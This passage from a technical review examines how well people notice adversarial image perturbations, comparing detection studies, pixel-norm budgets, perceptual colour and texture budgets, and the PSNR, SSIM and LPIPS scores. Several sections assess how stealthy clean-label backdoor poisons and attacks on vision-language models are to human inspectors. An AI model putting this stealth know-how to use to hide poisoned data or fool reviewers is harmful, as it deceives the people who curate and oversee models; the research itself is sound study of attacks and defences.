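The value of 2.3 for side-by-side viewing is also not strictly comparable with the other two. The formula assumes that a person judges from one impression, but someone comparing two pictures may be judging the difference between two impressions that each vary. If so, the formula understates how well the person sees. Having the original helped a good deal, but these values can't establish exactly how much.

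The evasion attacks matter most for norm-bounded stealth, and detection rates varied widely among them. Students noticed only 23.3% of the Carlini–Wagner images when shown them beside the originals. That attack changed each pixel value by about 1.2 levels on average, compared with 7.6 for the fast gradient sign method. If the nine attacks are weighted equally, students noticed about 67% of the images from the other eight. Most of those eight attacks had a budget of 8/255, which Liu and colleagues judge too strong for people to miss.

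Hidden Trigger, the clean-label poison that relies on feature collision, belongs to a group of backdoors that spread noise across the whole image. Its poisons changed each pixel value by 9.9 levels on average, so the changes must have exceeded 8/255 in many places. Liu and colleagues report that 70% to 80% of users noticed the images in this group, and they describe clean-label poisons as highly detectable with or without a reference. Their explanation is that a network learns a backdoor only from a strong feature, and that noise strong enough to supply one is also strong enough to see. This is plausible for the attacks they rebuilt, but three noise-based backdoors are limited evidence for a general rule.

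### Rating pictures of people beside their originals

Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*, attacked models that locate a person's joints in a photograph. They then showed 36 people 31 pairs of images, with the original on the left and the altered version on the right. Participants scored each pair 1 if they perceived no difference, 2 if they perceived a difference that did not annoy them, and 3 if the difference annoyed them. The perturbation budgets ranged from 1/255 to 32/255.

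Shah and colleagues report a 47.93% probability that a random person perceives a perturbation of 8/255 in a random image. They fitted a normal distribution to the scores, and their figures match the share of that distribution above 2. But a person who gives a 2 has already seen a difference, so the cutoff should be between 1 and 2, which would give a higher probability.

The mean scores allow a check that does not depend on the fitted distribution. If every score was 1, 2 or 3, a mean of 1.96 implies that between 48% and 96% of the scores were above 1. The share is 48% if everyone who saw a difference gave it a 3, and 96% if they all gave it a 2. The same calculation gives a range for each budget.

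| Budget | Mean score | Published probability of perceiving the change | Range implied by the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1.14 | 1.0% | 7–14% |
| 2/255 | 1.15 | 1.1% | 8–15% |
| 4/255 | 1.44 | 17.3% | 22–44% |
| 8/255 | 1.96 | 47.9% | 48–96% |
| 16/255 | 2.54 | 77.9% | 77–100% |
| 32/255 | 2.86 | 97.8% | 93–100% |

At the three smallest budgets, the published probability of noticing the perturbation is below the lowest value the mean score allows, and at 8/255 it is right at that minimum. The probabilities of annoyance have the same fault. At 16/255, a mean score of 2.54 requires at least 54% of the scores to be 3, but the published figure is 25.4%. A reader who takes 8/255 as the point where half of people notice is therefore probably putting the threshold too high.

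Shah and colleagues do not mention including any pairs of identical images, so readers cannot tell how many participants would have reported a difference where there was none. Some of the 7% to 14% at 1/255 may be false alarms. The 31 pairs were spread over six budgets, with only about five photographs at each, so one unusually plain background could shift a mean.

Results for faces were similar. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes a perturbation that people could add to their photographs to stop others from training an image generator to imitate them. Twenty-six volunteers saw 30 pairs of images at each of three perturbation limits and either chose the perturbed image or answered "both images are the same". They were correct 35% of the time at 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255.

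The paper treats 35% as chance because there were three options, and concludes that nobody could distinguish the images at 4/255. That holds only if people who saw no difference chose among the options at random. They would more naturally have said that the images were the same, which was always wrong because every pair contained an altered image. If the volunteers did this and never guessed, they saw the perturbation in 35% of the pairs. Settling the matter would require separate counts of "same" and wrong-side answers, which the published score combines. Wrong-side answers would indicate guessing, while a large number of "same" answers would mean that most of the correct answers were real detections.

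### Two tests from 2026

People also miss many perturbations at large budgets. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) presents an attack that makes commercial vision-language models describe a picture as if it were a different one. Participants saw 25 altered and 25 unaltered photographs in random order and labelled each as perturbed or clean. They identified 27.4% of the altered images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. The attack's success rate against Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rose more, from 69% at 8/255 to 94% at 16/255.

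The paper concludes that 58% of the images at 16/255 pass human inspection even when people know to look for perturbations. But these participants were extremely cautious about flagging images. They flagged only 2% of the clean ones, which puts their sensitivity (d′) at about 1.9. They told altered from unaltered images better than Liu and colleagues' students did without a reference (d′ of 1.2), although they caught a much smaller share of the altered ones. An observer with the same sensitivity and a cut-off halfway between the means for clean and altered images would have caught 82% of the altered images while flagging 18% of the clean ones. The sample at 8/255 is more favourable to the attack, with a false-alarm rate of 6.9% and a d′ of about 0.9. A halfway cut-off would have caught 67% of those altered images.

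If people must pick one image from a set, their caution about saying yes can't affect the result. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports a test in which annotators saw groups of five training images and had to pick the poisoned one in each. They chose wrongly in nearly 80% of the groups, about the rate expected from guessing. The result was similar for small CIFAR-10 pictures, larger ImageNet pictures and photographs of cars.

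This result counts against a general rule that clean-label poisons are easy to spot. But the test covered only one attack, and with 200 groups per collection its uncertainty is about 5 or 6 percentage points either way, so it can't exclude a slight ability to find the poisons. An ability that slight might help a curator who has thousands of poisoned images to examine, but not someone who judges a single image.

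### Noticing a change and being influenced by it

A perturbation can affect what people think a picture shows, whether or not they notice it as noise. Elsayed and colleagues studied this effect with a perturbation budget of 32/255, which they deliberately chose to be large enough to see. They point out that the definition of an adversarial example doesn't require it to be imperceptible. An image that changes a person's answer must change something in that person's perception.

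The researchers wanted perturbations that might also work on people, so they built them to fool ten classifiers at once and put a layer in front of each classifier to blur the image much as the eye does away from the point of gaze. Thirty-eight people sat 61 cm from a screen and saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns that cut short further processing. They chose between two names for each image, such as cat and dog. Some images were unaltered, and some carried a perturbation towards the wrong animal. Others carried that perturbation upside down, which kept its strength and texture but made it nearly useless against classifiers.

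People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up than when it was flipped. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes. In another condition, participants had to choose between two wrong names, such as "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane. In all three image groups, they chose the name that the perturbation targeted more often than chance, a bias that poor image quality alone could not produce.

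People with unlimited time generally named the animals correctly, so the brief exposure matters a great deal. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) later ran the cat-and-dog task without a time limit and found error rates of 13.5% with the adversarial perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one. They concede that, with perturbations this large, part of the original effect may have come from noise hiding the details that distinguish a cat from a dog.

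Their three main experiments set no time limit and used smaller budgets, from 2/255 to 16/255. Each had nearly 400 participants, who saw two altered versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a particular class. For example, they might see two almost identical pictures of a vase and choose the more cat-like one. In one experiment, the two versions were perturbed towards different classes and the question alternated between those classes, so anyone who simply chose the noisier picture would be right about half the time.

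People in the three experiments chose the version that the classifier also preferred more often than the 50% expected from guessing, by about 4 to 6 percentage points on average. This bias grew with the perturbation budget and was reliable even at 2/255. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) also reports that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary.

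Researchers still dispute how far people and classifiers respond to the same features. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often predict the label a machine would give to an adversarial image, even when the image looked like television static. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement was weak and varied with the images and answer choices. It fell close to chance when they controlled for those factors. People could often make an educated guess from a superficial feature such as colour. The later experiments used pairs of images made from the same photograph, which leaves much less room for such guesses, so the small bias in their results is harder to dismiss.

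These experiments show that a perturbation of 2/255 can affect human vision, but they don't measure whether a reviewer could tell which images in a dataset have been changed. A choice rate of 55% between two images, equivalent to a d′ of about 0.2, reflects how cat-like one altered picture looks relative to another. The results are compatible with the claim that people won't notice the perturbation, and the bird experiment directly supports that claim.

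### Why the results differ

At the common budget of 8/255, the reported rates run from 27% to more than 80%.

| Study | Pictures | Question | Share that were altered | Result at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | Birds, single images | Perturbed or not? | 80% | Over 80% flagged |
| Liu and colleagues | Six collections, beside the original | Identical or not? | 90% of pairs | 62.0% flagged (noise-based evasion attacks, some with other limits) |
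| *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack* | Faces, beside the original | Which one, or the same? | Every pair | 60.8% correct |
| Shah and colleagues | People, beside the original | How large a difference? | Every pair | 48–96% perceived |
| *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks* | Varied photographs, single images | Perturbed or clean? | 50% | 27.4% flagged |

Part of the spread in these percentages comes from differences in what participants were asked to do. An observer with a d′ of 0.9, the value for the varied photographs in the bottom row, would flag 27% of the altered images if she were as cautious as those participants. She would flag 67% if her cut-off were halfway between the averages for unaltered and altered images. With the same sensitivity, she would pick the altered image out of two about 73% of the time, and out of five about 45% of the time. Percentages from different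 tasks can therefore be compared only after they are converted to a common measure such as d′. This conversion is impossible for the faces and the pose images because those tests had no unaltered pairs.

Participants' expectations also shift their cut-off for flagging an image. If examples have taught them that a perturbation can be barely visible, and 80% of the images they then see are altered, they have good reason to flag anything doubtful. But this readiness to flag images is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the birds and the varied photographs. Even if the bird participants had flagged 30% of the originals, their d′ at 8/255 would have been about 1.4, still well above 0.9. The examples and the repeated birds may also have improved their sensitivity by teaching them what to look for.

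All of these participants knew to look for alterations, so the results are weak evidence about people who don't suspect any. They also don't show what a trained inspector could do with plenty of time and a zoom function. A better test would measure participants' caution directly. *SCOOTER* (2025) is a framework for testing changes that aren't limited by a pixel norm. Participants see a mix of real and altered images and rate their confidence on a five-point scale, so researchers can calculate hit and false-alarm rates at several cut-offs from a single session. Six of the 106 images are attention checks, and the framework excludes people who fail them, which would have helped with the random answers from Mechanical Turk.

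Picture size also differed. Liu and colleagues shrank ImageNet photographs to 200 × 200 pixels but enlarged the small images in their other collections fourfold, so their overall averages lean towards conditions in which noise is relatively visible. Image content had a similar effect. They found that noise was harder to spot in ImageNet's complex scenes and that students caught most attacks on synthetic digits with clean backgrounds. The blurred backgrounds often found in bird photographs and the smooth skin in portraits also hide noise poorly.

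Attacks with the same ε can produce different noise. In a further test from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks*, ten participants each saw 40 images from four attacks, all at 16/255, and had to choose the 20 that looked most perturbed. They chose 84% of the images from AnyAttack but only 30% of those from M-Attack. These percentages show how the attacks rank, not how often people would detect them, because all 40 images were altered and participants had to choose half. AnyAttack changed each value by about 14 levels on average and M-Attack by about 8, which fits the ranking. But SSA-CWA changed values by about 15 levels, and participants chose only 54% of its images.

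## Why one budget does not give one level of visibility

Anyone who sets a single budget assumes that images equally far from the original are equally hard to tell from it. Sen and colleagues tested this assumption by fixing the pattern of a change and having people increase its strength until they could see it.

### The same distance in every direction

Take a photograph x₀ and a direction v, which sets which pixel values change and in what proportion. Adding av to the photograph gives a stronger version of the same pattern as a grows. At some strength, a_v, an average observer starts to see a difference. If a distance d matches perception, this just noticeable image must be equally far from the original whatever the pattern:

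$$d(x_0 + a_v v,\ x_0) = \text{the same value for every } v.$$

The test needs no view about the right budget, because it only compares thresholds with each other.

The experiment used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 × 299 pixels, or 268,203 values. Two of the ten directions followed the noise from real attacks, one made with the fast gradient sign method and the other with projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps. Each of the other eight changed a chosen set of values by equal amounts, raising those below 128 and lowering the rest. The sets ranged from the red value of one pixel to the whole picture.

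Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change and submitted the image when it first looked different. They could step back to the original at any time. In the eight designed directions, they could give up if they saw no change at 128 levels. Sen and colleagues recruited 68 Mechanical Turk workers with strong records and included four check trials in which the picture suddenly became very noisy at step 20. They kept only the 42 who stopped between steps 18 and 22 in all four.

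*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, gives more of the thresholds. The table shows medians.

| Photograph | What changed | Values changed | Threshold (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | Fast gradient sign noise | nearly all | 4 |
| Panda | Whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 |
| Panda | Central square, 101 × 101 pixels | 30,603 | 6 |
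| Panda | 96 scattered pixels, all channels | 288 | 31 |
| Panda | 288 scattered pixels, red only | 288 | 57.5 |
| Cat | Central square, 101 × 101 pixels | 30,603 | 12 |
| Cat | Central box, 8 × 12 pixels | 288 | 35 |
| Cat | 288 pixels around the eyes, red only | 288 | 37 |
| Cat | 288 scattered pixels, red only | 288 | 62 |

The typical participant noticed the fast gradient sign noise on the panda at 4 levels, but didn't notice the small box on the cat until it had changed by 35. A limit of 8 therefore admits some panda images that people can tell from the original and excludes some cat images that they can't. Some of the excluded images are successful attacks, since the classifier called the cat a lynx once the box had changed by 20 levels. A different ε would reduce one error but increase the other. A limit of 35 would admit noise almost nine times as strong as people needed to see it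 on the panda, and a limit of 3 would exclude even more changes that people can't see.

This comparison is slightly unfair to norms in general, because it involves two photographs and the box covers only 96 of 89,401 pixels. The L2 norm would at least register the difference in area. But other pairs in the table remove that objection. When s values all move by a levels, the general p-norm is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p} = a\,s^{1/p},$$

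so two patterns that change the same number of values should become visible at the same a, whatever p is. On the cat, 288 changed red values became visible at 37 levels around the eyes and at 62 when scattered. No choice of p can account for that difference.

For the panda, the fast gradient sign noise and the whole-picture change both moved nearly every value by the same amount, yet the thresholds were 4 and 9.5 levels respectively. The whole-picture change mostly lowers the contrast and creates few new edges, while the attack produces noise. When the whole-picture change was limited to a central square, people noticed it at 6 levels instead of 9.5, even though extending a change to more pixels can never reduce its p-norm. Sen and colleagues suspect that the border of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal.

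### What the ratio κ can establish

To put a number on the mismatch, Sen and colleagues divide the largest threshold distance by the smallest:

$$\kappa(d) = \frac{\max_v\, d(x_0 + a_v v,\ x_0)}{\min_v\, d(x_0 + a_v v,\ x_0)}.$$

A distance that matched perception would have a κ of 1. The reported κ for the L2 norm is 143 for the panda, 96 for the macaw and 90 for the cat. For the L-infinity norm, κ is about 14 for all three.

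The L2 ratios depend heavily on how participants who saw nothing are counted. On the macaw, the whole-picture change reached its threshold at an L2 norm of 4,402 levels. Dividing that by the κ of 96 gives a smallest threshold distance of 46, which must come from changing a single red value. But about half of the participants gave up on the single-value changes, and these ratios exclude them. If half gave up on the macaw too, the true median threshold for the single-value change is above 128 and κ is below about 34. The paper's second method treats the thresholds of people who gave up as infinite and uses the first quartile instead of the median. It gives ratios of 46 to 163 for L2 and 17 to 24 for L-infinity.

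None of these choices brings κ close to 1. Projected gradient descent became visible on the macaw at an L2 norm of 1,049, so the visibility thresholds for two patterns that spread over the whole picture differ by a factor of 4.2. People who gave up on single pixels do not affect this ratio.

κ can't rank one measure against another, however. Taking the square root of a distance, and of the budget with it, admits exactly the same images as before, but it also takes the square root of κ. The L2 norm's 143 for the panda then becomes 12, which is lower than the 14 for L-infinity. The same caution applies to the enormous κ of 27,913 that the paper reports for 1 − SSIM on the panda. SSIM compares the local structure of two images, and 1 − SSIM grows roughly with the square of a small perturbation. Its square root has a κ of 167, much like L2. Only a value of exactly 1 survives every such rescaling,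 so κ is a sound test of whether a measure fits perfectly and a poor guide to how badly it fits.

The earlier version of the study instead divided each threshold distance by the photograph's own distance from a black image and looked for the measure with the smallest spread in these ratios, which was the 3-norm. Changing a measure's units does not affect this criterion, but taking its square root can still change the ranking of the measures. A safer ranking would use only the order of the distances, for example by checking how often a measure gives the larger distance to the more visible of two changes.

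Three photographs are enough to refute a general claim but too few to estimate how large the mismatch usually is. Every participant went through the trials in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have shifted the thresholds for particular patterns. Participants could also return to the original at any time with a few key presses. Without it, the differences between patterns would probably be even larger, because noise is easier to recognise on its own than a slight loss of contrast.

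### Norms and what people call the picture

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked whether people still name an altered picture correctly. They distinguish two possible claims about a budget: that a small norm is necessary for similarity, meaning every similar-looking image lies within the budget, and that it is sufficient, meaning every image within the budget looks similar.

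Slight rotations and shifts show that two images can look alike without being close in norm. In two such examples, 32 × 32 pictures of a dog and a horse, at least one pixel value changed by 0.87 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, though the pictures look much the same.

To test the second claim, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people through Prolific and asked each to label 25 small images, choosing from ten labels. One group saw the originals, another saw images altered to fool a classifier while staying similar to the originals, and a third saw images altered to mislead people as well. The first row of the table uses the L0 norm, which counts the changed pixels.

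| Size of the change | Pictures | Originals named correctly | Altered to stay similar | Altered to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4–5% of pixels on average | Handwritten digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity of 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the digits, a member of the team edited each image by hand until it looked like a different digit, which takes changing only a few well-placed pixels. For the photographs, a program raised or lowered SSIM while keeping the norm within the same limit. The large gaps between the last two columns show how much the arrangement of a perturbation matters when its norm stays about the same.

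These studies don't show that people misread images at today's usual budgets. An L-infinity norm of 0.1 is 25.5 pixel levels, over three times the usual 8. Sharif and colleagues found no published limit for what people can't see, so they chose an L2 limit of 6, which is twelve times the 0.5 that RobustBench uses for the same images. Sen and colleagues add that people may notice a change in a normal-sized image well before it alters how they label it, so labeling tests miss much of what an inspector would see.

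### The case for keeping norms

Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with more than 100 citations, used pixel norms. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that these norms match perception well, half used them because earlier papers had, and the rest gave no justification.

A better argument for norm bounds is that they are convenient, as Goodfellow (2018) notes in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. Any laboratory can check whether one image is within 8/255 of another without observers or a calibrated screen, and all will get the same answer. If a classifier fails within that limit, the finding is true whether or not anyone can see the change. On this view the small perturbation is a simplified test case, and Zhao, Liu and Larson relay the point in *Adversarial Color Enhancement* that small perturbations were only ever meant as an abstraction.

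A benchmark still needs a reason to prefer one norm over another, and Goodfellow judges norms by how well they preserve labels. If every image within the budget shows the same thing as the original, a classifier that changes its answer must be wrong. L-infinity has an advantage here. Among the handwritten digits he compared, a 7 and a 9 were only 3.21 apart under L2, but 0.996 apart under L-infinity, where the maximum is 1. An L-infinity limit of 0.3 would rule out turning one into the other while allowing noise with an L2 norm of 8.4 (0.3 on each of 784 values).

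This criterion also needs testing on people. In a study by Sharif and colleagues, photographs perturbed at an L-infinity norm of 0.1 did not meet it, as people's accuracy dropped from 91% to 36%. The study does not establish whether the criterion holds at 8/255.

Good results on a norm benchmark also don't guarantee security in general. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that models hardened against L-infinity perturbations remain vulnerable to small rotations and shifts. It argues that any single, simply defined type of perturbation is probably insufficient.

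### Budgets that follow texture

Some researchers keep the idea of a budget but make changes cost more where people see them more easily. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*, rely on masking. They compute the standard deviation of the pixel values in the 3 × 3 square around each pixel and divide the change by it:

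$$D(x', x) = \sum_i \frac{|\delta_i|}{\mathrm{SD}(x_i)}.$$

A change of 8 levels counts as 8 against the budget in a patch of sky with a standard deviation of 1 level, but only 0.4 in gravel with a standard deviation of 20. At each step, the attack alters the pixels that do the most to fool the classifier per unit of budget, and it stops when the budget is used up.

The formula has weaknesses, given what is known about masking. A clean edge between two flat colours has a high standard deviation, so the formula penalizes changes there only lightly, even though edges hide noise poorly. In a perfectly flat area the standard deviation is zero and the penalty is infinite, so a working program needs to set a minimum standard deviation. The total also doesn't distinguish a scattered change from one that forms a visible shape.

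The evidence in Luo and colleagues' section on human perception is their own reading of a few rows of example images. They also report that their attack achieves the smallest distances under D, as expected, since they designed it to keep D small. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) also relies on example images. It shows that changing a few pixels by at most 0.05, or about 13 levels, can leave visible specks on a uniform background, and that scaling the limit to local variation moves the changes to places where they are harder to see.

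Better evidence for avoiding plain regions comes from the side-by-side test of the entropy-based attack, although it doesn't support any particular formula or limit.

### Budgets that use colour distance

A norm on red, green and blue values gives equal weight to equal changes in each channel, but the eye is more sensitive to changes in some channels than in others. In *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019) added random noise of up to 15 levels to a bright green square, first in the green channel and then in the blue. The noise was visible in the green channel and, by their account, imperceptible in the blue.

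They replaced the norm with CIEDE2000, a formula from the International Commission on Illumination for the perceived difference between two colours. Its main terms are the differences in lightness (L), colour strength (C) and hue (H):

$$\Delta E_{00} = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta L'}{S_L}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}\right)^2 + \Delta R}$$

The weights S come from large studies of human judgements, and ΔR corrects for an interaction between colour strength and hue. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), people generally can't perceive a colour difference below 1, need to look closely to see one between 1 and 2, and see one between 2 and 10 at a glance. Zhao and colleagues calculate the difference at every pixel and take the L2 norm of the results.

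A test on 1,000 photographs compared the colour-distance version of the Carlini–Wagner attack with the original. Both versions always produced the wrong answer the attacker had chosen. With the largest computing allowance, the colour-distance version's perturbations were nearly twice as large by the usual L-infinity norm (an average of 15.6 levels, against 8.5 for the original) but about 40% smaller by total colour difference (68, against 114).

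It is less clear whether people would see the improvement. Each photograph has 299 × 299 pixels, so dividing the totals by 299 gives a typical difference per pixel of about 0.23 for the new version and 0.38 for the original. Both are well below 1, though some individual pixels changed far more. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit may be slight when perturbations are small. They expect it to matter more when an attacker wants the classifier to be very confident in its wrong answer, which requires a stronger perturbation.

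They report no test with observers and rely on example images. The colour formula corrects the weighting of the channels, but it has no term for a pixel's surroundings or the fineness of a pattern, so it leaves out the effects of position and shape. To account for texture, they tried reducing the penalty for colour changes in busy areas. They concede that neither their method nor ordinary perturbations work well in smooth areas with weak colour.

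Better measures also lack some of the convenience that made norms popular. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) avoids CIEDE2000 because its complicated formula makes attacks slower to compute, and instead uses a simpler colour distance that matches perception less closely.

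## How PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS score a pair of images

Researchers who don't want to design a new perturbation budget can keep the pixel norm and report a general image score as evidence that an altered picture still looks like the original. The usual choices are the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), the structural similarity index (SSIM) and learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), each of which compares the two images and gives a single number.

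### PSNR

PSNR is a rescaled average of the squared pixel changes. For an image with n values and changes measured in brightness levels,

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \delta_i^2, \qquad \mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}.$$

PSNR is measured in decibels (dB). Higher values mean a closer match, and identical images have an infinite PSNR. The mean squared error (MSE) is the squared L2 norm divided by n, so for images of the same size PSNR ranks alterations exactly as the L2 norm does, regardless of their position or pattern. An alteration with an L2 norm of 3 on a 224 × 224 photograph gives a PSNR of 42.2 dB, whether the attacker spreads faint noise across the image or turns three black pixels white. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, give blur as another case where PSNR fails, because it changes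 the look of a picture a great deal but the squared error only a little.

An L-infinity budget guarantees a minimum PSNR. If no value changes by more than ε levels, no squared change exceeds ε², and neither does their average. Therefore

$$\mathrm{PSNR} \ \ge\ 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\varepsilon}.$$

| Budget | Lowest possible PSNR |
|---|---|
| 2/255 | 42.1 dB |
| 4/255 | 36.1 dB |
| 8/255 | 30.1 dB |
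| 16/255 | 24.0 dB |
| 32/255 | 18.0 dB |

Attacks that change most pixel values by nearly the full budget end up near this floor. When Liu and colleagues measured their rebuilt attacks, the six with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 had average PSNRs between 30.4 and 32.8 dB. Because that budget already guarantees a PSNR above 30 dB, such a score is no extra evidence that the attack is stealthy.

Averages over many images can also mislead. SmoothFool, an attack that makes smooth perturbations, had a higher mean MSE than the fast gradient sign method (65.3 against 59.2) but a higher mean PSNR (34.4 dB against 30.4), so the two averages rank the attacks in opposite orders by how much they changed the images. This is probably because PSNR depends on the logarithm of MSE. If one image has an MSE of 1 and another 129, their mean MSE is 65 and their mean PSNR is 37.6 dB, but two images that both have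 an MSE of 65 have a mean PSNR of only 30.0 dB. A few barely changed images can therefore raise the mean PSNR of an attack that badly damages the others.

### SSIM

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, introduced SSIM on the assumption that human vision is highly adapted for extracting structure from a scene. Software slides a small window over both images, usually in greyscale. A common choice is 11 × 11 pixels, with more weight at the centre. In each window it finds the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each image's pixel values, and the covariance σ_xy between the two images. Three terms compare the windows:

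$$l=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1},\qquad c=\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2},\qquad s=\frac{\sigma_{xy}+C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_3}.$$

The first term compares luminance (here the mean pixel value), the second contrast and the third structure. The constants prevent division by numbers near zero. Their usual values are C₁ = (0.01 × 255)² ≈ 6.5, C₂ = (0.03 × 255)² ≈ 58.5 and C₃ = C₂/2. The window's score is the product of the terms, and the image's score is the average over all windows. Scores can range from −1 to 1, and identical images score 1.

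Suppose an attack adds noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 8 levels, unrelated to the picture. The mean of the window does not change, so l is 1. The variance rises from σ_x² to σ_x² + 64, the covariance stays at σ_x², and the product simplifies to

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{2\sigma_x^2+C_2}{2\sigma_x^2+64+C_2}.$$

In a flat patch, σ_x is 0, so the SSIM is 58.5/122.5 ≈ 0.48. In a textured patch with a standard deviation of 50 levels, the SSIM is 5,058.5/5,122.5 ≈ 0.99. Both patches have an MSE of 64, so their PSNR is the same, 30.1 dB.

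| Standard deviation of the patch | SSIM after adding the noise | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 30.1 dB |
| 5 | 0.63 | 30.1 dB |
| 10 | 0.80 | 30.1 dB |
| 20 | 0.93 | 30.1 dB |
| 50 | 0.99 | 30.1 dB |

SSIM imitates masking by penalizing noise less in textured patches. To keep a window's SSIM at 0.95, an attacker can add noise with a standard deviation of 1.8 levels to a flat patch, 8.3 levels to a patch whose own standard deviation is 25, and 16.3 levels to one whose standard deviation is 50. In textured areas, the permitted noise grows almost in proportion to the background's contrast, much like the thresholds that Sebastian and colleagues measured in people.

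The luminance term similarly resembles Weber's law. Brightening every pixel in a patch by 8 levels leaves c and s at 1 but lowers l to 0.998 if the patch's original mean was 128, and to 0.976 if it was 32. SSIM therefore penalizes a uniform change more in dark patches than in bright ones, though it penalizes uniform changes far less than noise of the same norm.

But the imitation is crude. A window split by a clean edge, with half its pixels at 100 and half at 200, also has a standard deviation of 50, so noise there scores 0.99, as it does on gravel. People see noise much more easily on a clean edge. The formula also has no term for viewing distance or the fineness of the noise.

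Two alterations of a plain mid-grey image, 224 pixels square, show that PSNR and SSIM can both rate a visible change as much smaller than one that may be invisible. The first alteration brightens a central square of 100 × 100 pixels by 8 levels, which raises its luminance by 14% and is easy to see. The PSNR is 37 dB, and the SSIM of the whole image is about 0.99 because only the windows that straddle the square's border lose much. The second alteration covers the image with the finest possible stripes, alternating between levels 120 and 136. A typical observer may not be able to see these stripes at normal size on a desktop screen, but their PSNR is 30 dB and their SSIM about 0.48.

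### LPIPS

LPIPS compares what a trained neural network, usually an image classifier such as AlexNet or VGG, computes from the two images. The network processes each image in successive layers, and each layer produces a grid with a list of numbers, called activations, at every position. Each number belongs to one channel, which responds to a particular kind of pattern. In early layers, this might be an edge at a certain angle.

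Software runs both images through the network and keeps the activations from several layers (five for AlexNet and VGG). At each position it divides the list of activations by its length, so that the list has an L2 norm of 1. It then subtracts one image's list from the other's, multiplies each channel's difference by a weight, and adds up the squares. Finally it averages over the positions in each layer and sums the layers:

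$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|\,w_l\odot(\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat y^{\,l}_{0hw})\big\|_2^2.$$

Here ŷ is the normalised list, H_l and W_l are the height and width of the layer's grid, and ⊙ means channel-by-channel multiplication. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean a larger difference. The score has no natural unit, and its maximum depends on the weights.

A position with only two channels, both with weight 1, illustrates the normalisation. If the activations change from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the normalised lists are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the squared difference is 0.08. If they change from (30, 40) to (31, 39), the activations shift by the same amount, but the squared difference is about 0.0008, a hundred times smaller. A faint disturbance therefore counts for less where the network already responds strongly. This may work somewhat like masking, although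 a network's response to a flat area depends on its training as well as on the picture. If both activations double, from (3, 4) to (6, 8), the normalised list stays the same and the position contributes nothing.

Zhang and colleagues learned the weights from human judgements and did not allow negative ones, because a larger difference in one feature should never make two images count as more alike. AlexNet has 1,152 of these weights, and about half are zero, including 80% of those in the first layer and 28% in the fifth. The score therefore leaves out most of the network's simplest features and depends more on its later ones.

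### The judgements behind LPIPS

Zhang and colleagues collected about 484,000 of these judgements from Mechanical Turk workers, who looked at 64 × 64 pixel patches. In most trials, a worker saw an original patch with two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the original, taking about three seconds. The distortions included shifts in brightness and colour, several kinds of random noise, blur, warping, JPEG compression, and the flaws neural networks leave when they restore or recolour a picture. They did not include adversarial noise.

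The next table shows how often each score agreed with people's choices on patches not used for fitting. Guessing would give 50%. The last row shows the expected agreement between one person and the others, which is well below 100%.

| Score | Ordinary distortions | Flaws made by neural networks | Output of real image software | Average of all six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 59.9% | 77.8% | 60.3% | 63.2% |
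| SSIM | 60.3% | 79.1% | 59.8% | 63.1% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 73.9% | 83.4% | 65.3% | 69.8% |
| Another person | 80.8% | 84.4% | 69.5% | 73.9% |

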